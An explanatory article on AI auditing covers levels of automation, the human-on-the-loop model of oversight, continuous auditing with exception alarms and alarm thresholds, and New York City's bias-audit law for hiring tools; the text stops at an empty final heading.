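# Levels of automation in AI auditing and the human-on-the-loop model of oversight

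## AI audits, levels of automation and where the human stands

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against stated norms, claims or standards. The system being audited, called the target system, might be a program that scores loan applications, a customer-service chatbot, or an AI agent that runs commands on a company's computers. People can do all of this checking themselves or hand parts of it to software. Because AI models can now run tests, read long records and draft findings, a person can hand over nearly all of the audit and only watch. In this arrangement, called human-on-the-loop oversight, the machine's verdicts take effect unless the person steps in. It is hard to know whether that person would notice a wrong verdict, and the answer depends a good deal on which parts of the audit the machine has taken over.

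### What an audit is and who performs one

Definitions of an AI audit vary in scope, but they all require criteria to check the system against. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) uses the definition from a 2026 MIT Press book by the Marquand House Collective, which describes an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) includes the system's development and use as well as the system itself, and allows the criteria to be technical, organisational, legal or ethical.

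They also separate an audit from a test. Take the claim that an image classifier keeps a certain minimum accuracy when noise of a given strength corrupts the pictures. A tester adds the noise and measures the accuracy. An auditor has the further job of judging whether that measurement, together with whatever else is on file, is enough to support the claim, and of stating how far the conclusion reaches. (A claim about fog or blur would need evidence of its own.)

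Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote the book, gave a narrower definition in an interview, Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*: an audit means probing a system and measuring its outputs without direct access to its internals. This definition suits a researcher studying a platform whose owner will not cooperate, but it is much less suited to an auditor who reads source code, training data or an AI agent's logs. People now give that kind of reading to AI models, so the wider definition is more useful for audits in which machines do the work.

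An auditor's position affects what they can see and whom they might not want to upset. A developer's own staff usually audit a system to check the quality of its code, data and models, make it more trustworthy, and comply with outside rules (*Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025). They know the system and can examine it before release, but they work for the company whose claims they are checking. Diakopoulos thinks the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit doing it, and when a product team checks its own product, he would rather call that an "evaluation" or "assurance".

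A developer can instead hire an outside firm, which is somewhat more independent, but the developer still picks and pays the auditor. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore want audits to disclose who selected and funds the auditor, and whether the auditor ever helped to build or run the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of the leading AI companies, adds standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a friendly auditor. It also adds cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and audit roles.

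Some auditors are outsiders whom the developer neither chose nor pays, such as academics, journalists, campaign groups and public authorities. They are the freest to criticise but usually have the least access. Diakopoulos points out that an external auditor can examine a system before deployment only if invited or if the law requires it.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies, with the right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Krywko reported objections to the proposal that month in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, an article for Scientific American. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects evaluators who work inside a company to befriend its staff and then find it difficult to criticise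 them. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

Most current AI audits fall short of what the word "audit" implies. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a scoping review of audits that examine whole AI systems, compares the literature with three conditions: the auditor must be independent, the audit must consistently follow a standard or certification scheme, and it must examine the system as a whole for risks that arise at that level. The audits readily met the third condition, but they were selected with it in mind. Most had no independent outside auditor, and more than 66% were concepts or proposals. In aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete a specific training course before they may certify anything. The review concludes that AI audits of this kind look more like evaluations than formal audits,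 which seems fair.

Even a strict audit does not fix problems by itself. Diakopoulos describes audits as producing information, which other people must then understand and apply. It therefore helps to divide the work into four steps: gathering evidence, analysing it, reaching a verdict, and acting on the verdict. Different people or machines may carry out each step.

### Auditing of AI and auditing with AI

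An audit of AI examines an AI system, while an audit with AI uses one as a tool, as when an accountant has a model read a client's invoices. Either can happen without the other. A researcher who types questions into a chatbot and tabulates the answers by hand is auditing AI without using AI as an audit tool, and the accountant's invoices may have nothing to do with AI.

An auditing agent is an AI model with tools that carries out some or all steps of an audit of another AI system. Its appeal is largely that it can handle more material than human auditors can. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours automated procedures wherever feasible, partly for consistency and partly because monitoring can then continue as the target system changes. Continuous auditing takes that idea furthest, with software that checks a system in near real time against preset criteria and reports exceptions to an auditor. Chiodo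 told Krywko that an auditor with access to a million documents gets exactly as much done as an auditor with access to none. A machine that can read the million documents partly answers this complaint. But his main point, that auditors need access to people, still holds, because they can't question a log about why a team decided to skip a test.

Combining the two also creates a problem that a manual audit does not have. The auditing tool may be wrong in ways that are hard to see, and may even share weaknesses with the target. Owotogbe and colleagues want somebody to check automated alerts before anyone treats them as evidence of a fault. That requirement leaves open who checks, when, and with what power to change the result. Engineers have worked on this division of labour since long before AI audits existed.

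### Levels of automation

A level of automation is how much of a task a machine does without a person. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. A distant operator cannot comfortably steer every movement, so the vehicle must manage some of them alone while the operator supervises. The scale sets out how the two might share a decision. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restates it roughly as follows.

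| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries out its suggestion |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
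| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program selects the case for report |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, without regard to the person |

The steps between levels are not equally large. If the person is absent, the system does not act at level 5 but does at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the person has no say before the system acts, and the levels differ only in how much the person learns afterwards.

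A single automation level for a whole job hides too much. The main contribution of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's 2000 paper was to split the job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. These stages also fit audits fairly well.

| Stage in the 2000 model | Audit step | Example of the work |
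|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathering evidence | Sending test questions, collecting logs |
| Information analysis | Analysing the evidence | Computing error rates, sorting suspicious cases |
| Decision and action selection | Reaching a verdict | Judging whether the system meets the standard |
| Action implementation | Acting on the verdict | Withdrawing, repairing or clearing the system |

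The third row fits auditing least well. An operator in a control room decides what to do next, whereas an auditor decides whether something meets a standard, and someone else often chooses the remedy.

Suppose a pharmacy wants to know whether its chatbot ever recommends more than the maximum dose of a medicine. A program sends the chatbot 20,000 questions overnight, and a second AI model marks 150 of the answers as suspicious. These steps are almost entirely automatic. In the morning, a pharmacist reads the 150 answers and decides which of them break the rule, and the pharmacy's managers meet to decide whether to take the chatbot offline. These last two steps are manual. The audit can therefore be accurately described both as highly automated and as one in which a human makes the decision.

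The second description is the one likely to mislead. The pharmacist can overrule a wrong mark because she has the answer in front of her. But if the second model passed over a dangerous answer, that answer is among the 19,850 she never opened, and her authority over the verdict doesn't help her find it. A person at one step can catch an earlier mistake only if there is some sign of it in the material that reaches her.

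### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

"On the loop" comes from military writing about drones and autonomous weapons. In its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, the US Air Force expected people to move from being in the loop to being on it, where they would monitor the execution of decisions made by the aircraft's software.

Having a human in, on or out of the loop differs in whether a machine's verdict takes effect when the human does nothing, and whether anyone could have stopped it. With a human in the loop, no verdict takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the verdict takes effect unless the person watching stops it. With a human out of the loop, the verdict takes effect and no one is in a position to stop it. On the ten-point scale, level 5 is in the loop and level 6 is on the loop.

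A fourth term, human in command, belongs on a different axis from the other three. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) describes it as people determining the high-level functioning of the AI. In an audit, the person in command decides whether to run the auditing agent, which systems it audits, which criteria it applies, and when to switch it off. They can do this without taking part in any individual verdict.

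Other writers divide the levels differently enough to change what a label means. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS's catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses four levels. The last column below gives the result of the do-nothing test for each.

| Level in the catalogue | The person's part | Examples in the catalogue | If the person does nothing |
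|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Takes part in every decision | Forecasts, decision support | Nothing takes effect |
| Human in the loop | Takes part in most decisions; can also correct automatic ones afterwards | Face suggestions for photos, emoji suggestions | Mostly nothing takes effect |
| Human on the loop | Mainly supervises; can correct decisions afterwards | Spam filters, automated credit decisions | The decision stands |
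| Human out of the loop | Decides only whether to use the system, and perhaps its settings | High-frequency trading, robot vacuum cleaners | The decision stands |

"In the loop" in the do-nothing test is close to "human control" in the catalogue. The more important difference is timing. Poretschkin and colleagues count a person as on the loop even if that person cannot intervene at every moment, so long as they can override or compensate for the decision later. Their borderline case is a fraud detector, which they count as on the loop if people can overturn its decisions afterwards and as out of the loop if they cannot. The value of a later correction depends on what has happened in the meantime. A bank can approve tomorrow a loan that its software refused today, though the delay does the applicant some harm, but an auditor who has published a finding that a company's product is dangerous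 will struggle to take it back.

The catalogue's bottom row, out of the loop, also overlaps with what Chiodo and colleagues call being in command. Both terms correctly describe someone who can only choose whether to use a system and how to set it up.

Owotogbe and colleagues classify people by their powers instead. They ask audits to state whether a person only reviews a system, can intervene in its operation, or has final authority over its actions. The do-nothing test misses these differences. Someone with final authority might be in the loop, if nothing proceeds without her approval, or on it, if actions proceed but her veto is binding. Being able to read the results, without any other power, puts a person neither in the loop nor on it. Of the 128 practitioners in their survey, 104 agreed that audits should define such levels of participation. More than half of the respondents were under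 25, and two-fifths had less than a year's experience in assessing robustness, so the result is weak evidence of how experienced auditors divide the work.

Chiodo and colleagues look at how far the person's contribution can change the outcome. They treat the human as an oracle, which in the theory of computation is an outside source that a program can consult in the middle of a calculation. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and the power to halt the machine does not count. "Trivial monitoring" involves no real queries, an "endpoint action" involves exactly one, whose answer is the final output, and an "involved interaction" involves more than one, with no limit fixed in advance. They illustrate the three with a route planner. A driver can take or ignore the one route on offer, choose among several, or answer a series of questions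 that might end in advice to go by train.

In an audit, the corresponding reviewers would be one who can only accept or strike out a verdict, one who chooses among several possible findings, and one who can send the auditing agent back for more evidence as often as she likes. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because the person has more chances to notice a problem before the end. But it also makes the process less predictable, and they argue that explaining what such a system did unavoidably trades off against deciding who is responsible for it.

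Their scheme and the do-nothing test can classify the same case differently. They match trivial monitoring with being on the loop, but a driver who ignores the suggested route goes nowhere, so the do-nothing test puts him in the loop. Requiring a person to sign off every verdict may therefore sound like strong control but give that person no influence beyond the power to reject it.

### Three hard cases

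A reviewer who must approve each of an auditing agent's verdicts before it takes effect is in the loop. But if she approves 3,000 a day, an eight-hour day without a break gives her 9.6 seconds for each one, which is perhaps enough to read a summary but not to open the evidence behind it. Under that pressure, people tend to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, which researchers call automation bias. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that when users overestimate an application, it can end up running with more autonomy than anyone intended. That has probably happened with this reviewer. Her employer could check by adding verdicts known to be wrong to the queue and counting how many she rejects.

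A supervisor who has ten seconds to veto each verdict before it takes effect is on the loop, at level 6 of the scale. He has almost the same time as the reviewer, so he can check about as much. But if a phone call interrupts them, her queue stops, while his verdicts take effect unexamined. Ten seconds may be enough to check a verdict on a single chatbot answer that plainly names a lethal dose. It is not enough to check a finding that rests on several hundred pages of logs, so there the supervisor is on the loop but has no real chance to catch a mistake. Laws that require human oversight have to deal with this gap between having the power to intervene and being able to use it.

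The third person receives only monthly totals of systems checked and faults found. She is out of the loop for any individual verdict, because it takes effect before she hears of it and the totals don't identify it. She may well be in command, if she can suspend the auditing agent or change its criteria. But totals are a poor basis for deciding whether to do either, because wrongly flagged systems and missed faults can cancel out and leave the monthly count looking normal. A spot check of individual cases would show her some of these errors. If she could also overturn the wrong verdicts she found, she would be on the loop according to Poretschkin and colleagues' catalogue. She would still be out of the loop by the do-nothing test, because each verdict would have taken effect before she reviewed it.

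## The 2022 proposal for continuous auditing of AI systems

Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) proposed in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* that software should check AI systems almost constantly, and considered what human auditors would still do. They criticized audits that assess a system at only one point in time. Many AI systems change little between updates, but some keep learning from new data, so a system that met a standard in March may fail it by June even though nobody meant to change it. Auditors who work by hand are also slow compared with the systems they examine.

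The 2022 proposal adapts continuous auditing from accounting to AI. Its definition requires checks against norms and standards but deliberately leaves out "principles", because software cannot check a principle until somebody has turned it into a norm or standard. According to the proposal, continuous auditing would probably suit a company's internal auditors better than outside ones, because the software needs constant access to the target system. This is a serious limit, since internal auditors have little independence.

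### From assistant to human on the loop

Minkkinen and colleagues describe two ends of a range of automation. At the low end, software assists the auditors, for instance by giving them extra information about an algorithm's fairness, and they do the rest of the audit. At the high end, software does most of the audit, and the auditor's role resembles that of a human on the loop, who should intervene when an automated decision is wrong. The paper has little on the levels in between and leaves the division of labour between people and machines to later research.

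Minkkinen and colleagues took the human-on-the-loop model from *A Choices Framework for the Responsible Use of AI* (Benjamins, 2021), which is about AI in general, and applied it to the auditor. Richard Benjamins, who worked at the Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica, argued that AI is neither ethical nor unethical in itself, and that how responsibly it is used depends on the choices of the organisations that develop or apply it. He argued that they would decide better if they went through those choices methodically. One such choice is how closely people supervise an automated decision.

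The terms were already in use. *Let Me Take Over*, a paper on human control of AI, cites the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, which list human in the loop, on the loop and in command as ways to achieve oversight. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* applies "on the loop" to a person who can intervene during a system's design or who monitors its operation, so an engineer who helped design a system and never looked at it again might qualify. The definition in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) is stricter and nearly equivalent to the do-nothing test.

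That is close to what Minkkinen and colleagues had in mind, but the stricter definition requires only that an intervention be possible, while their auditor is supposed to intervene when a decision is wrong. She therefore needs a way to identify wrong decisions, and continuous auditing uses an alarm for this.

### How an exception alarm works

Accountants were building such alarms by the end of the 1980s. In *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications*, Groomer and Murthy (1989, reprinted 2018) added code to a company's own programs to continuously capture information that an auditor might need. In *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems*, Vasarhelyi and Halper (1991, reprinted 2018) described a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed for the company's internal auditors, who had to deal with large computer systems that left no paper trail.

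The AT&T system mostly stayed outside the programs it checked, since probes inside them could slow them down. Vasarhelyi (1996), in *CPAS/CCM experiences*, explains how it worked, using telephone billing as an example:

1. The billing system's regular management reports go over a network to a separate audit workstation. Software there extracts the figures and stores them in a database.
2. The software picks out direct measurements, called metrics, such as the number of bills due, the number held back because of serious errors in the data, and the total amount billed.
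3. It compares related metrics. The amount billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus those that failed checks, plus or minus any change in the value of invoices held over.
4. It compares the result with a standard for that day or week, which allows for seasonal variation. If the gap is too large, an alarm appears on the screen.
5. Someone investigates. Who that is depends on how serious the alarm is.

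Vasarhelyi recommends four levels of alarm. The lowest reports faults in the auditing system, and the second goes to the managers who run the billing. The third alerts the auditor and triggers an "exception audit", and the highest warns the auditors and top management of a crisis. Tests that auditors would normally do once a year can run every day this way, and ultimately the auditor needs to step in only when there is an exception.

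The auditor is in the loop when an alarm sounds, because she examines the case before anything happens. Otherwise, the absence of an alarm is in effect a finding that nothing needs her attention, and that finding stands unless she chooses to check, so she is on the loop at best. AT&T's auditors could have checked, because the workstation also let them open copies of the original reports, but auditors have little reason to do so when a system is supposed to alert them to problems.

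A lot therefore depends on where the threshold is set. Vasarhelyi admits that most organisations probably lack the data and experience to set one well, and expects them to learn by using the system. If so, their first thresholds would be the least reliable. AT&T's developers tested their prototype on two very large financial systems and found that the knowledge they needed was spread among many more experts than they had expected.

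### What existed for AI in 2022

Minkkinen and colleagues looked for tools and frameworks that could be used for continuous auditing of AI systems. Through targeted searches, they chose 22 frameworks (conceptual models) and 13 tools that could be applied in practice. They gave each one a point for every feature it had out of six: collecting data, working automatically, using criteria fixed in advance, covering legal requirements, working in real time, and repeating its checks regularly. Seven scored five or six points, which counted as high suitability for continuous auditing. Ten scored three or four (medium), and 18 scored two or fewer (low or uncertain). Regular repetition was the least common feature.

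Not all seven items in the survey were continuous auditing systems ready for use. One was guidance from the UK's data protection regulator. Another, capAI, is a procedure for showing that an AI system conforms to the EU's AI Act, and consists of an internal review protocol, an external scorecard and a summary data sheet. Fairlearn is software that offers a dashboard for examining how an AI system treats different groups, along with algorithms for reducing unfairness. This puts it near the low end of the range of automation, where the auditor makes judgments using information from the tool.

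Counting all six features equally is also questionable. A tool that collects data, runs automatically, and applies fixed criteria and legal requirements would score four points and rank as medium even if someone ran it only once. Yet Minkkinen and colleagues treat automation, real-time operation and repetition as the features that make an audit continuous. They call their conclusions provisional and say the field was too young for a systematic review. Their safest finding is that few of the 35 were designed for continuous auditing.

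The 2022 proposal also discusses adapting the systems accountants already had. Those systems track business processes, such as purchase orders and invoices, so they would need considerable rework before they could check an AI system against a norm.

### AuditMAI and what came after

*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) addresses how to get usable records out of an AI system, a step that comes before any alarm. It draws four requirements from workshops with partners in two industrial research projects.

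In the first project, a federal agency was using machine learning to extract key details, such as the operator and the applicable law, from environmental permits so that people could search for them. Users could correct the software's suggestions. The second project was a shared platform where small companies stored health data from their apps and researchers could analyse the data with the users' consent.

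| Requirement | What the two projects showed |
|---|---|
| Identify the relevant records over the system's life | The permit audit concentrated on the system in use; the health audit followed data through the whole platform |
| Collect records flexibly | The systems used three programming languages and many file formats, and some logs had a fixed structure |
| Automate the collection and management of records | Both projects needed this; the developers did not want to log by hand |
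| Make analysis easy | The permit auditors had limited technical knowledge; the health auditors wanted ready-made queries and the option to write their own |

The auditors asked practical questions. The permit system's operators asked how its average confidence changed over time for each type of detail, and the agency's legal analysts asked whether a particular run had succeeded. On the health platform, operators asked whether the consent check had been done, and analysts asked which software libraries a study had used.

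Software can answer all of these questions, but a person still has to interpret the answers. A model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, and a run can extract the wrong law and still finish without errors. The users' corrections, which the permit system also recorded, would be better evidence of mistakes. AuditMAI automates evidence gathering and makes the analysis easier, but people still have to judge the results. Waltersdorfer and colleagues consider this human evaluation and interpretation crucial.

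A prototype called AuditBox implements part of the researchers' design. In 2024 they knew of no set of tools that met all four requirements, although MLflow, a common program for tracking machine-learning models, partly met the second and third. They had not yet evaluated the framework as a whole, and warn that their choice of projects and their own involvement may have biased the requirements.

Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, tried out an audit procedure for machine-learning systems in two organisations. They also want audits to be continuous, but in slower rounds. People plan the audit, collect and test the evidence, report, and then decide what should start the next round, which might be a date or an event such as the system's use in a new social setting. A year later, *Can AI be Auditable?* still listed the lack of standard tools and metrics among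 the field's main problems. Meanwhile, developers have built auditing agents, which can look for faults that nobody has written a rule for.

### How a threshold decides what the auditor sees

A billing system has to balance, so any unexplained gap is suspicious. Most properties of an AI system vary by chance from week to week, and the auditor has to decide how much variation to ignore. The following example is illustrative. A lender's software normally approves 60% of applicants from a certain group, and an automatic audit checks 400 of its decisions on that group every week. The standard error, which measures how far the weekly rate typically strays from 60% by chance, is

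√(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 0.0245, or about 2.45 percentage points.

The lender sets the alarm to sound when the approval rate falls more than three standard errors below normal. That threshold is about 52.7%, so 210 or fewer approvals trigger the alarm.

Suppose an update lowers the software's underlying approval rate for the group to 55%. An average week now has 220 approvals, which is too many to set off the alarm. The alarm sounds only when chance pushes the number low enough, which has a probability of about 17% in any one week. Over twelve weeks, the probability of at least one alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.17)¹², or about 90%. The average wait for an alarm is nearly six weeks, by which time the lender has turned down around 115 people it would have approved before the update.

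A threshold of two standard errors, at about 55.1%, would catch the change sooner. The table gives the chance of an alarm in a single week under each threshold.

| Underlying approval rate | Alarm at three standard errors | Alarm at two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (no change) | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 58% | 1.5% | 12% |
| 55% | 17% | 52% |
| 50% | 85% | 98% |

The first row shows that a false alarm comes about once in 14 years with the stricter threshold and about once in ten months with the looser one. With the looser threshold, a lender that watches 50 such groups would get more than one false alarm a week. A small audit team would probably choose the stricter threshold of three standard errors, and would then miss most of the weeks in which approvals had fallen to 55%.

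The lender could also check the total for each twelve-week period. With 4,800 decisions, three standard errors would be only about 2.1 percentage points, so an underlying rate of 55% would almost certainly set off the alarm, though perhaps too late for the people refused in the first few weeks.

The choice of normal rate matters as much as the threshold. If the software keeps recalculating that rate from recent weeks, a slow decline can become the new normal without causing an alarm. If the 60% rate was already unfair, an alarm that reacts only to change will never reveal it, but a comparison between groups, as in New York City's bias audits, might. An alarm also doesn't prove a fault. The auditor would have to find out whether something else explains the change, such as more people with low incomes applying that month.

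### Do automated auditors need auditors?

Minkkinen and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. AI systems need audits because they are opaque and unpredictable.
2. Software that audits them may be opaque and unpredictable too.
3. The auditing software therefore needs an audit.
4. If similar software does that audit, it needs an audit as well, and so on without end.

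The proposal's main advice is to keep auditing systems fairly simple and transparent, which would make the second step false. This works for the lender's alarm, because anyone with the records can recalculate the approval rate and the threshold by hand, so nobody needs another program to check it. It works much less well for a language model that reads thousands of pages of logs, because a tool simple enough to check by hand could not do that job.

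The 2022 proposal also suggests that some body examine and certify auditing products. It assumes that, at least at first, this will be easier than checking a complex AI system and its effects on society. But a certificate only covers the product as it was when examined. If the vendor updates its auditing tool every month, the certificate goes out of date, like the periodic audits that continuous auditing was meant to improve on.

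Their third suggestion is to adapt the "three lines of defence", an established scheme for managing risk in companies. The managers who run a system are the first line, the risk management staff are the second, and internal audit is the third. An error would have to get past all three, but they all work for the same company. *Can AI be Auditable?* notes that outsiders do not see internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

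The fourth reply comes from Metcalf and colleagues, who in 2021 described a similar problem in impact assessments as "the assessor's regress". They concluded that the chain of justification ends only when the assessor is legitimately accountable to a forum. A regulator or court might serve as that forum, since it can demand reasons and decide whether they are good enough. This is probably the best of the four replies, because it does not require the last checker to be infallible. Human auditors can be wrong too, and financial auditing works without an endless series of them. But the forum needs the right information. If the lender told a regulator only that its alarm had not gone off all year, the regulator would learn very little without knowing the alarm's threshold.

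A more practical answer to part of the problem is for testers to plant faults in a system and count how many the auditing software finds, as developers of auditing agents have since done. The testers already know what the faults are, so they don't need another auditor to judge the software, at least on faults like the ones they planted.

### Does automation free people to oversee more?

It would be natural to conclude that continuous auditing reduces human control, since machines take over work that people used to do. Minkkinen and colleagues accept that it can be seen this way, but they also offer an argument for the opposite conclusion:

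1. Machines take over the mechanical parts of auditing, such as processing data.
2. This frees some of the human auditors' time.
3. The auditors spend that time on higher-level auditing and oversight.
4. What they gain in this way outweighs what they lose by giving up the mechanical work.
5. So handing oversight tasks to machines can increase human oversight.

The 2022 proposal adds that this depends on designing the system appropriately, and it contains no data on whether this happens. The second, third and fourth steps could each fail.

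Continuous auditing may not free up auditors' time. Vasarhelyi thought that an approach like AT&T's probably cost more to start than a traditional audit, and found that keeping its store of expert knowledge up to date became very important. Investigating false alarms also takes time. If the lender with 50 groups chose the looser threshold and each false alarm took two days to investigate, false alarms would take up nearly half of one auditor's working week. If the system did save time, the lender might employ fewer auditors.

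If auditors have time left, spending more of it on alarms will not help them find what the alarms miss, but checking randomly chosen decisions can. In a single week after the lender's update, for example, the software wrongly refuses about 20 of the 400 applicants, and the alarm has a 17% chance of sounding. If an auditor instead picks 30 of the 400 decisions at random, there is about an 80% chance that they include at least one of the 20 wrongful refusals. Reviewing the 30 files at 20 minutes each would take her ten hours, but automation is supposed to free up that sort of time.

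She would still have to recognise the wrong refusal. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) is sceptical that people can do this with complex systems in general, and warns that relying on any human in, on or near the loop to oversee them could be disastrous. It cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who faced false alarms of a nuclear attack in 1983, and whose job was to apply his own technical knowledge before alerting the leadership. An auditor who has only dealt with alarms may lack such knowledge of the system behind them.

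Vasarhelyi, by contrast, found that auditors tended to understand a system more deeply under continuous auditing, provided that they, and not a systems analyst, worked out the rules for checking it. This supports the argument, but it applies to the people who write the rules. Their successors will inherit rules that already work and may never learn why a threshold was set where it is. Regular work on unflagged cases would teach them some of this, so a lender that wants more oversight from automation should set aside hours for such cases before counting any time as saved.

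## New York City's bias audits: software computes, the auditor judges

Since July 2023, New York City has required bias audits of AI software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, bars employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. These audits are far less automated than what Minkkinen and colleagues had in mind. The required test consists of a few divisions, which a spreadsheet can do, but people still have to decide which numbers to divide and what the results mean. The law gives them a lot of freedom in both decisions.

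### What the law requires

The New York City Administrative Code (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The audit must at least test for disparate impact, which occurs when a tool favours some groups over others, intentionally or not. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to compare candidates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. Auditors need not look at age or disability.

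Before using a tool, an employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. This applies even if the tool only screens CVs at an early stage. The duties fall on the employer, not the vendor, although most employers lease their tools and have no direct access to the code or training data.

An independent auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgment. The rules exclude anyone who has helped use, develop or distribute the tool. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor chooses the auditor, and the city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

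### How the impact ratio works

The central figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. Then:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 applicants from one group and 45 of 150 from another. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The first group's ratio is 1 by definition.

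Some tools give candidates a score without selecting anyone. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above that median. The rest of the calculation is the same.

A ratio of 0.75 would fall below the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines on hiring. As Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*, under the guidelines a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio below 0.8 does not prove unlawful discrimination, and discrimination is still possible when the ratio is above 0.8.

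Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city department's answers to common questions, explains that the law requires no specific action based on the audit's results. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3, can comply by publishing the figure and giving notice. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different city agency handles those claims.

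The four-fifths rule also does not account for sample size. In the example, a standard test for comparing two proportions gives about a 5.3% probability of a gap at least this large if the tool treated both groups alike. The gap therefore narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, even though the ratio is below 0.8. If the groups instead had 2,000 and 1,500 applicants and selection rates of 40% and 36%, the ratio would be 0.9, above the four-fifths threshold, but the probability of a gap at least that large by chance would be only about 1.6%. The city has set no requirement for statistical significance, so an auditor has to decide how much weight to give either result.

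The city first proposed comparing groups' average scores, then switched to scoring rates, the share of each group scoring above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that neither measure can reliably detect bias, because neither captures differences over the whole range of scores. For example, a tool might score 100 men and 100 women and place 50 of each above the median, for an impact ratio of 1. If the 20 highest scorers were all men and the employer interviewed only them, no woman would get an interview.

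Software can do all the arithmetic. Fairlearn, the fairness toolkit from Minkkinen and colleagues' survey, calculates selection rates by group and the ratio of the lowest to the highest. But a toolkit can also compute that ratio from bad data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a tool that their firm, Eticas, built for the New York tests. They still ran into problems with the reliability of the data and with which demographic groups it covered.

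In these audits, software does most of the analysis, while people assemble the evidence and reach the verdict. Arithmetic mistakes are fairly easy to catch because anyone with the table can redo the division. Gerchick and colleagues found published audits in which a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants. Readers are much less likely to notice if the auditor used the wrong applicants.

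### What the arithmetic leaves open

The employer usually makes the first decision, which is whether the law covers its tool. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. For example, the law covers a tool whose score gets 36% of the weight when an interview and a written test get 32% each. If the employer changes the weights to 32%, 34% and 34%, and never lets the score overrule the other two, the law no longer covers the tool.

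If the law applies, somebody has to decide how much of the hiring process to audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole process around it. A fair score can still lead to unfair hiring if recruiters use it differently for different people.

Auditors must normally use historical data from the tool's real use, which may come from several employers and several kinds of job. An employer may rely on pooled data if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data". The city's only requirement for test data is an explanation of where it came from.

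In a small group, one person can change the result. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Four are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, and three of them score above the median. Their scoring rate is 75%, which ties for the highest. If one of the three had scored below the median, the group's impact ratio would have fallen from 1 to 0.67.

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Those four men are 2.4% of the sample, so the auditor can't exclude them. In the city's other worked example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women. They are 17 of more than 2,500 applicants, so the auditor could leave that ratio out. The summary would still have to justify the exclusion and give the group's size and selection rate. A careful reader could then calculate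 the missing ratio, but few job applicants are likely to do so.

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. Auditors must report how many people they left out for this reason, but the city forbids them to guess the missing answers or infer them with software. This prevents errors from wrong guesses, but the results can still be skewed because people who declined to answer may have fared differently from those who answered.

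### Turning judgments into criteria

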